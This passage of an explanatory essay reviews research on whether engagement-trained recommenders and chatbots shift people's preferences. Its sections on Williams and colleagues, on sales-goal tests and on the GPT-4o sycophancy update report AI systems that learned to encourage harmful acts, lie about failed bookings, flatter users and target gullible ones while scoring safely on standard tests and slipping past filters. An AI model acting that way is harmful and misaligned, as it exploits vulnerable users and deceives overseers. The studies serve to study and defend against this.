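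Yang and colleagues simulated about 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys and games, all played by the language model Qwen3-8B. Each buyer started with a written profile based on a real person's history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered five products, the buyer picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the picks. Every five cycles, the language model rewrote the profile based on the buyer's whole history, with the original profile as an anchor. In the model by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, original preferences fade completely.

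The generative recommenders kept buyers' lists more distinct than two conventional ones did. Yang and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of products that two buyers' lists shared by the number that appeared on either list, so two lists of five with one product in common score 0.11. After 15 cycles with office products, the average overlap was 0.06 and 0.11 for the generative systems, and 0.14 and 0.22 for the conventional ones. But all four systems increasingly concentrated on a small set of popular products. One generative system also narrowed in a way that was only partly visible in the product lists. The ten most common opening pieces of its product codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last.

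These figures describe what the recommenders offered, not whether the buyers' preferences changed. The simulated buyers also had to pick one of the five products every time, whereas a real Ruth could close the app. The simulated Ruth has to add another prank to her history, and the next version of the recommender learns from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the simulated buyers against real ones and that they ran each configuration only once.

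### A chatbot that learns whom to exploit

Training a chatbot on users' reactions is closer to the adaptive generators people worry about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already safety-trained. In most of the experiments, the same model also played the users and rated the replies. The researchers treated conversations with especially good or bad ratings as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They then repeated the process with the new version.

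They did this in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim that the booking went through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
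| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives better ratings after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion and rewards agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found this surprising because new behaviour arises in their training method only through random sampling, and the original model almost never behaved badly, apart from some cases in the advice setting.

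The users' preferences hardly change in this experiment. Conversations last one or two exchanges, and in the therapy conversations the user wants the drugs before the chatbot says anything. The chatbot mostly learns to exploit existing desires and blind spots. The advice setting comes closest to changing what someone wants, because the user starts out undecided. But that result depends on assuming that people who take the harmful action enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

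Real users in therapy conversations wouldn't all reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which most users preferred sensible advice. Each user had a short background description, and the descriptions of exploitable users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the chatbot could learn to use other clues.

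Targeting works because no single style of reply pleases both groups. It also makes the harm hard to detect. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model, so a company running these tests before release would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both partly backfired. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

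The other remedy, which often helped, was to use a different language model to find and remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may well let such a remark through because it looks innocent. In therapy talk, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed.

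The experiment doesn't test the incentive to invest in changing a viewer over months. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. A better training method might produce a different result.

### Tests on other models

Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. Those models are still small and old by the standards of late 2026. Later studies used newer models but also changed the experiment in important ways.

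*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also trained models on simulated reactions, but without one-to-one conversations. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained each model on whichever of two versions most of the audience preferred. The characters' tastes never changed. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version. The two exceptions were large. In one, disinformation in social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while the same training method raised it from 1.7% to 4.8% for the other model.

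El and Zou also tested one of their results on people, which few of these studies do. Participants preferred the trained model's sales pitch to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. A message that a simulated audience likes can therefore appeal to real people too, at least when they are choosing between two product descriptions.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models but did not train them. The researchers gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had simulated customers mention a difficulty in their lives. In one case, an airline customer said that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

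Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the option they had instructions to sell, and 12 used the customer's distress or money problems to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in at most 2.1% of its replies. Many recent models will therefore target a vulnerable person when a company tells them to, but this doesn't show whether they would learn to do so from thumbs-up ratings alone. GPT-6.1-sol's restraint is encouraging, but it may not last through such training, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct also behaved well in therapy conversations before Williams and colleagues started training it.

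Developers with real users have found that thumbs-up ratings are easy to game. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in production whose developers built a model to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. They decided not to use its predictions directly as a training reward, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so the predictions favoured flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on real users' reactions increased positive feedback in live tests, but also created opportunities to game the reward. This supports the assumption behind the therapy-talk experiment that thumbs-up ratings can reward the wrong things. But flattering users at the end of a conversation is much less serious than identifying gullible users and encouraging them to take drugs.

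### How fast would a real viewer drift?

A simulation can show that something is possible. After the therapy-talk experiment, it is no longer safe to assume that a safety-trained chatbot won't produce manipulative replies through random sampling, or that a 2% minority is too small to affect its training. Simulations can also uncover mechanisms that would be hard to spot in a log, such as a starting mix that reverses a viewer's preference.

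Simulations are also useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The reactive viewer's original taste always pulled her back, but nothing pulls viewers back under the rule Wei and colleagues use. Researchers therefore need to find out whether real tastes have such a pull and how strong it is.

The simulations don't measure how quickly real people's preferences would drift, because the researchers set the speed through the parameter β. If a generator's output stays the same, a viewer's preferences move halfway towards it in one round when β is 0.5, and in 69 rounds when β is 0.01. A round also has no fixed length in the model. If it is an evening, 69 rounds are about ten weeks, but if it is the month between two retrainings, they are nearly six years. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's opinions. Those experiments support the idea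 that people adapt to what an AI system produces, but they don't show that β is 0.01 rather than 0.0001.

The 2% figure in therapy talk is a similar assumption. Williams and colleagues chose it to test whether a small minority would be enough, not to estimate how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

Estimates of these numbers have to come from studies of people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India in which participants talked to an AI system about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and in their behaviour when real stakes were involved. A simulation could use effects like these to set the size of each step, but it would also need an estimate of how much of each change wears off before the next conversation.

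## What generating content adds to selecting it

If a company trains both on engagement, a system that makes clips for Ruth has the same objective as one that picks them. But a generator can also do some things that a recommender can't, so it might change more than the scale of the problem.

Most obviously, a generator isn't limited to the closest match in a catalogue. *TailorMind* (2026) describes a method for generating posts and videos from a person's history. Zhou, Liu and colleagues point out in the paper that a recommender also has to wait for creators to notice a new interest, make something for it and publish it.

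A generator can also change one feature of a clip at a time, whereas two clips from a catalogue usually differ in presenter, pace, music and subject at once. If Ruth prefers one catalogue clip to another, it is hard to tell why.

Chatbots can use what people say as well as what they do. If Ruth types that the pear tree in a clip reminded her of her late father's garden, the system has a personal association that a record of her skips wouldn't reveal. Feedback may also arrive faster, because a conversation supplies a new reaction every minute or so.

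Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, group similar points as "feedback-loop tightening". They mean a closer connection between what a system observes about a user, how it adapts and how it influences the user next. Their list also includes memory that lasts between sessions and the use of one assistant for many purposes. Something Ruth says while asking for advice about her sister could then affect what the assistant suggests when she shops. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, not as a demonstrated difference in how strongly the two technologies affect people.

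### Does a generator gain more by changing people?

In theory, generation could weaken the incentive to change Ruth's tastes, because it can increase how long she watches with her original tastes as well as with changed ones. In the earlier example, she watched six minutes of each gardening clip and eventually all ten minutes of each prank, so pranks led in total viewing time from the third clip. Suppose a generator makes gardening clips so good that she watches nine minutes of each. Over *n* clips, she would watch 9*n* minutes of gardening or 10*n* − 9 minutes of pranks, so pranks would lead only from the tenth clip. If she watched every gardening clip to the end, pranks would never lead.

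This reassuring result depends on the ten-minute ceiling. If the company instead rewards total minutes watched per week, more viewing nearly always increases the reward. The reward is then lower when Ruth watches three perfect gardening clips and goes to bed happy than when she can't stop watching.

A system that generates content might also change people's tastes more easily than one that only selects it. Suppose gardening is at 0 on a scale and pranks are at 1. Ruth starts at 0 and watches only clips within 0.2 of her current taste, each of which moves her taste halfway towards the clip. A catalogue with nothing between 0 and 1 can't move her. A generator can make a clip at 0.2, perhaps of a gardener who keeps spraying himself with the hose, which moves her to 0.1. The next clip can be at 0.3, and after eight clips her taste is at 0.8 and she will watch an ordinary prank. On a big platform,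 someone has probably already filmed the gardener with the hose, so the gaps may be small for common tastes. Generation should matter more for unusual combinations of tastes.

### Kuaishou's generated ads

The clearest deployed example comes from Kuaishou, whose platform has over 400 million daily users. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes video ads from its predictions of viewers' interests.

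The system first describes every existing video twice, once by content, such as people, objects and topics, and once by creative style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. It turns each description into a short sequence of codes. The first code approximates the description, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. In their tests, Cheng and colleagues used four codes for content and four for style, and each code had 8,192 possible values. Ads for nappies and for pushchairs might have the same style codes but different content codes.

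A recommendation model takes a user's profile (age, gender, region and type of device) and past behaviour, and predicts the codes of the video that user will want next. The prediction takes about a tenth of a second. An ordinary generative recommender then looks for an existing video with those codes, but Kuaishou's system can generate a new video to match them.

Next, an instruction model translates the codes into a script that sets out each shot, with its camera movement, pacing and style. For an ad, the model also receives information about the product. Three "video generation agents", which are one language model with three different prompts, then carry out the script. One plans the pictures, another the speech and music, and the third the subtitles, transitions and appeals to buy. They use separate tools to produce the footage and sound, and can revise the result up to twice. Each video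 takes about three minutes to make. In one example from the paper, the system tailors an ad to a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care, household essentials and good value.

The reward for a candidate video *y* is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{feedback}}(y) - \sum_{c \in \{a,\,q\}} \lambda_c(t)\,\max\bigl(0,\ \tau_c - R_c(y)\bigr)$$

where *a* stands for the match with the user's predicted interests and *q* for video quality. $R_c(y)$ is the video's score on each of these, $\tau_c$ is the minimum acceptable score, and $\lambda_c(t)$ is the penalty for each point below the minimum. The training process adjusts the penalty according to how far videos fall short. The feedback term combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with predictions from Kuaishou's ranking models, because real reactions are too sparse and too slow to train on alone.

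Suppose one video scores 5.0 on feedback and meets both minimums, while another scores 5.3 but falls 0.1 short on interest match. If the penalty is 2 per point of shortfall, the second video wins 5.1 to 5.0, but if the penalty is 4, it loses 4.9 to 5.0. More feedback always raises a video's total, while a better match or higher quality stops raising it once the video meets the minimums.

The minimum for interest match probably doesn't protect against drift, because it compares the video with what the system currently predicts the user wants. Kuaishou continually retrains the recommendation model on new clicks, watch time and purchases. If Ruth drifted towards pranks, her predicted codes would drift too, and a prank video would count as a good match.

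Three minutes is too long to keep someone waiting, so Kuaishou stores the generated videos and looks them up by code. If it has a video with the right content and style, it shows that one. If only the content matches, it shows the stored video and queues the missing style. If nothing matches, it shows the nearest video and queues the missing one. A user may therefore see an ad that the system made for someone else with the same predicted interests. The catalogue grows in response to demand without waiting for human creators, but not every viewer gets a new video.

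In live tests, the full system earned 1.87% more ad revenue than Kuaishou's existing generative recommender. Cheng and colleagues credit this gain to the generated videos, but the improved interest codes had already raised revenue by 0.90% without generation. That leaves a little under 1% for generation and the new reward together, which is still a lot of money for an advertising business of this size. But people may have bought more because the ads suited what they already wanted, and the tests, which measured revenue, could not distinguish that from a change in what they wanted.

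### Ads trained on clicks

Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, have gone further in training a generator on people's reactions, though neither company's system makes ads for a particular viewer.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text. They used past ads that had run in several versions with the same image, title and target audience but different wording, so any difference in clicks was mostly due to the text. They trained a second model on pairs of these versions to predict which text would get more clicks, and used its scores as the reward for training AdLlama.

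In a ten-week test in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either AdLlama or a version that had only learned to imitate good examples. The AdLlama group's ads got 6.7% more clicks per view (about 3.3%, versus 3.1% for the other group). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be small. Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their ads with AdLlama. They could edit or reject its suggestions before viewers saw them. AdLlama had only one round of training on past data, so it didn't keep learning from reactions to its own ads.

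ByteDance's system comes closer to a continuing loop. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses a strategy for a product's video ad, such as replacing the music or making a new clip from a reference, and plans the video in detail. The system made 12 videos for each product and showed them to TikTok users at random. Bu and colleagues counted a video's results only after it had at least 1,000 views, then used the best and worst videos in each group to train the reward model and the generator.

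After this training, the click-through rate was 2.72% higher than for the version trained only on examples, and clicks led to purchases or other results 2.63% more often. The value to advertisers, which weights each result by the advertiser's bid for it, rose by 9.61%.

Bu and colleagues also trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality, partly to catch clickbait. In offline tests, a generator trained on predicted clicks alone beat the original on predicted clicks in 61.0% of comparisons, but on quality in only 51.7%. A generator trained on both rewards beat the original on predicted clicks in 60.5% of comparisons and on quality in 55.9%, so protecting quality barely reduced the gain in predicted clicks. However, the human judges rated only the videos themselves, not their effects on viewers.

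These results show that companies can train generators on large numbers of real reactions and get more of those reactions. They provide little evidence about how generation compares with selection, because both tests compared one generator with another. They also show why changing one feature at a time may be less useful for a single viewer than it sounds. To reliably detect a rise in click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, a company would need about 120,000 views of each version, more than Ruth could supply in the rest of her life. A system could learn some things about her from fewer views, because watch time carries more information per view than clicks do and some of her reactions would be much stronger than this. But it would still have to learn most of what works on her from people like her.

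Some evidence suggests that knowing the viewer would help. ByteDance's reward model picked the better video in only 60.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Bu and colleagues suspect its accuracy was low partly because it had no information about the viewer.

### Messages written for one person

Experiments on persuasion test more directly whether it helps to write for a particular person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 to write messages for people with particular personalities or values, including iPhone ads for extraverts and introverts. Participants who were more extraverted preferred the ads for extraverts, and those who were more open to experience preferred the ads written for that trait. The ads for agreeable people had no such advantage.

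Telling participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities didn't noticeably weaken the effect. This fits the view that influence can work even when people know about it, although liking an ad that suits you is hardly manipulation.

People can also prefer an ad without wanting the product more. In one study, each participant saw all the iPhone ads, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay about $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts. Matz and colleagues then ran a stricter, preregistered study in which each person saw only one iPhone ad. People still rated an ad as more effective when it matched their personality, but the match had no significant effect on what they would pay.

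Studies of political messages are similarly split. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), summarising their own earlier experiment in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, reported that messages written to suit people's demographic traits were no more persuasive than generic ones, though they expected other studies to find an advantage.

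*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The facts did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

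The 81% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%. The effect looks smaller on the five-point scale that participants used, where a simpler analysis gives a difference of about a third of a point. It was not statistically significant for the topics on which people had the strongest opinions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments and compared personalisation with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale. With only a basic instruction to persuade, the models moved people by 8.3 points on average.

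| Change to the chatbot or its message | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising it to the user | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
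| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

Personalisation had the smallest effect in the table. None of the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point, even when they gave the model the person's starting opinion and their own written explanation of it. However, every chatbot in the experiment, personalised or not, could read what people said during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal.

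The two sets of results may be compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room for facts, choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. But Salvi and colleagues also used far smaller groups, so they may have overestimated the effect.

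The reward-model method is a small version of the feedback loop that people worry about. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion, based on the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the system chose replies to move people towards a fixed opinion, not to keep them talking.

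These experiments also supply the fading rate that the simulations lacked. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. If shifts fade at a steady rate, that is about 3% a day. By the earlier formula, daily conversations that each added the same amount could build up to 30 to 35 times the effect of the first. But the first conversation moves people by several points on a 100-point scale, so 30 times that would far exceed the scale. Later conversations must therefore add much less than the first, and the important unknown is now how much less.

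Jacob Teeny, one of the researchers on the ChatGPT ad studies, told Kellogg Insight in May 2026 that social media with content that adapts to everything about a person was "not here yet" (*Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*).

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Persuasion experiments mostly measure opinions after one conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and measures something closer to a taste. It tests whether people who talk to a friendly chatbot come to want it more even as they enjoy it less. Psychologists call the enjoyment "liking" and the urge to continue "wanting". The two usually go together, but they can separate, as in addiction.

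The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity at different strengths. The versions ranged from one that was warm and chatty, claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship, to one that was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether the conversations were personal or about politics, and whether the model could remember earlier ones.

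In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging than before and the distant ones more so. Their sense that the AI understood them also declined, and it declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

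Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those who talked to a friendly version reported more sadness from the start, and their sadness grew faster over the month. At the end, they also expressed 5.8 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate experiment, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

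That last result is the closest thing so far to a measured induced shift from generated content. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference can't be due to the kind of person who chooses a friendly chatbot. The difference was also in how much people wanted a certain kind of experience, rather than in their opinion on a political issue.

For individuals, the pattern was mixed. Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trend in liking and wanting. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more, while 23% wanted it more and liked it less. This last group included people with distant versions too, and the friendly versions added only modestly to it, by about one person for every 23 who used them. When the conversations were also personal, the number was one in 11. (The comparison there is with people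 who had political conversations with a distant version.)

The word "wanting" may overstate what the trial found. The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, so some of it may reflect the end of the study rather than a growing attachment. The schedule also fixed how often people talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether they would have chosen to come back more often, which is the behavior an engagement-trained system would be rewarded for producing.

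The choice of training signal could change how strongly a developer favours the friendly versions. Ratings collected after one conversation would favour them by a wide margin, but ratings collected after a month would give them a much smaller advantage. Counting return visits might favour them again, if people who are sorry to stop are more likely to return.

A moderate level of friendliness had the strongest effects, while the most intense version put people off. An adaptive generator could find the most effective level by trial and error, perhaps a different one for each user. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway to that level.

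Memory, by contrast, made little difference to most outcomes. People could easily tell whether the AI remembered them, and those whose AI did were slightly more inclined to see it as a friend, but memory had no effect on how engaging they found it. As in the persuasion experiments, the general style that everyone gets seems to matter more than personal details. But neither set of experiments tested a system that learns, week by week, which style works best on one person.

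Kirk and colleagues found no benefit from friendly versions for mental health or social life over the month. Li and colleagues describe two other studies. In a four-week study, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been doing worse for other reasons. In a three-week study from 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. The study's title states that human interaction came to feel more effortful and less satisfying. If that holds up, people could come to want a flattering chatbot more because it had made the alternatives less attractive, even if the chatbot itself became no more enjoyable.

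### When ratings changed ChatGPT

One product has already shifted in this direction by accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

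Users' own feedback partly caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other parts of the training. It adds that some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly off, but users responded well in live comparisons, and the company went ahead with the update.

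This is good evidence that user feedback can push a deployed generator towards exploiting people's weaknesses, as it did in the simulated therapy conversations. But it provides almost no evidence about whether users' preferences changed, because the update was out for only a few days. OpenAI also trained one model on everyone's ratings together and gave it to everyone, so the model wasn't tuned to each viewer.

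That is probably why the problem came to light so quickly. Users could compare their conversations and see that ChatGPT was flattering all of them. Li and colleagues point out that a tailored exchange may be visible only to the user and the provider, and that a reviewer who reads single replies can miss a pattern that built up over weeks. If the update had flattered only the 2% of users most likely to reward it, the other 98% would have had no flattery to report, and many of the 2% might have given the replies a thumbs-up.

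## How to measure whether a viewer would endorse the drift

To find out whether a system has changed people in ways they would reject, researchers would need three separate measurements, each with its own baseline. Complaints alone won't show this.

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| How far did Ruth's preferences move? | Her own answers and choices before she used the system |
| How much of that did the system cause? | Similar people whom the researchers randomly kept off it |
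| Does she endorse the change? | What she wanted for her future tastes beforehand, set against what she thinks afterwards |

Engagement records supply none of these baselines. They start on Ruth's first evening with the system, when her reactions already depend on which clips it happens to try, and they leave out everyone who doesn't use it. They show that she watched pranks, but not whether she is glad to have become someone who does. For this reason, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that measurement shouldn't be limited to engagement or continued use.

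Surveys can also conflate different kinds of change. People who use a chatbot for a month may agree with it more often, ask it for advice more often and feel less satisfied with their friends. Li and colleagues, who wrote about accumulative AI risks, classify these as a behavioural signal, a change in use and a reported outcome, and warn against treating them as interchangeable. They also want each study to specify which changes would count as adverse, and why.

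Testing the system's output requires no participants, but it measures exposure, not drift. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer requests for advice from 50 invented users, and checked how many useful options the answers left out. Personal information generally made the answers narrower, but someone who gets narrow answers may keep broad tastes.

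### Behaviour and stated values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what people say they value with what X promotes. In autumn 2024, 715 American users reported their values on a standard list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their "For You" feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

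The table shows the rank correlation between each user's own values and the values in different sets of posts, averaged across users. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are exactly opposite.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| That they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
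| That they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| That they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that share their values, but the posts the algorithm promotes from those accounts tend to express other values. In a replication, the figure for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ruth argues with strangers under prank videos, a system like this could treat her irritation as interest and show her more pranks. The researchers didn't test this explanation experimentally, and they have little data on it, since only about 65 of the 961 reactions they recorded from 149 people were replies. The comparison also seems to use one set of promotion scores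 for the whole sample. If so, it may show that X favours certain values in general, rather than that it misreads each person.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that for likes and reposts, which both match people's values fairly well. Whether behaviour diverges from stated values depends on which behaviour researchers count.

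On average, both Democrats and Republicans also thought the feed promoted values closer to their own than it did. If a survey had asked people whether their feed suited them, their answers would therefore have been too favourable.

### Asking about individual posts

Smitha Milli and colleagues had already audited the same platform, then called Twitter, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

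People said they wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political choices less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with hardly any increase in how much people wanted the tweets they saw, and with a decrease for political tweets.

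Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets by users' stated wishes. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about as common as before. People can sincerely ask for a feed that insults only their opponents, so a stated wish isn't necessarily one they would still hold after reflection.

Both audits compared wishes with behaviour at a single moment, so the gap they found isn't drift. But they do show that measures of wishes and measures of behaviour can disagree, even in direction. A researcher who tracked only Ruth's replies might conclude that her taste for pranks was growing during the month when she was getting sick of them.

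### Questions that people can answer

Part of the gap may come from how researchers match a person's words to her behaviour. PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 in which people said how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in AI responses, then rated real responses from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 people to responses from 21 models.

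The researchers first measured seven qualities from the text alone, for instance by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality did not reward responses more for scoring higher on these measures. The researchers then used each model's reputation for the quality among other participants. When someone's stated priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, a one-standard-deviation better reputation earned a response about 0.85 extra points, compared with 0.00 for the text measures. An analyst could therefore find either a mismatch or a modest match between words and behaviour in the same data, depending on how they measured the qualities.

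Specific requests were more informative about specific tastes. Ratings rose by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of response length, although the survey had never asked about length. They rose less with length among people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, but people's ranking of the seven qualities didn't predict how much their ratings rose with length. For Ruth, "Would you like to enjoy prank videos more by next spring?" is probably a better question than "How much do you value calm?"

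Chen and colleagues also found that behaviour can be an unreliable record of one person's tastes. They estimated how much each participant rewarded length and 11 other features in two random halves of that participant's conversations. The two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average, even though a separate analysis suggested that people do differ in lasting ways. Participants had a median of six conversations, far too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. If the two halves had come from different months, almost everyone's tastes would have seemed to change. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76.

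### How much people change anyway

Researchers need to know how much tastes change in ordinary life to judge whether a shift in Ruth's tastes is unusual. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, crowds and planning, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey.

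The researchers had complete ratings for 470 experiences that went ahead. In 17.5% of these, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. With a threshold of at least two points, the figure is 45.7%. People's preferences can evidently move a lot in two weeks without anyone trying to change them.

These figures still don't isolate natural drift. The calculation left out planned experiences that didn't happen, which could have served as a rough comparison, so it doesn't show how many ratings would have changed without the new experience. Some of the changes may come from people answering the same question differently on different days. The study also didn't keep participants away from feeds and chatbots, which may have induced some of the changes. The sample was unusual too. Of the 160 participants, 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, and all but one were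 under 40.

Participants also forecast their own future ratings at every survey. If people could forecast their natural drift accurately, researchers could attribute any departure from the forecast to the system and might not need a control group. But economists have described a "projection bias", in which people expect their future tastes to be more like their present ones than they turn out to be. This bias would make a system look more influential than it was. The survey researchers propose using the forecasts to test for projection bias, but they used the data only to set how often and how far simulated users change. We therefore don't yet know from the surveys how well people predict their own preferences.

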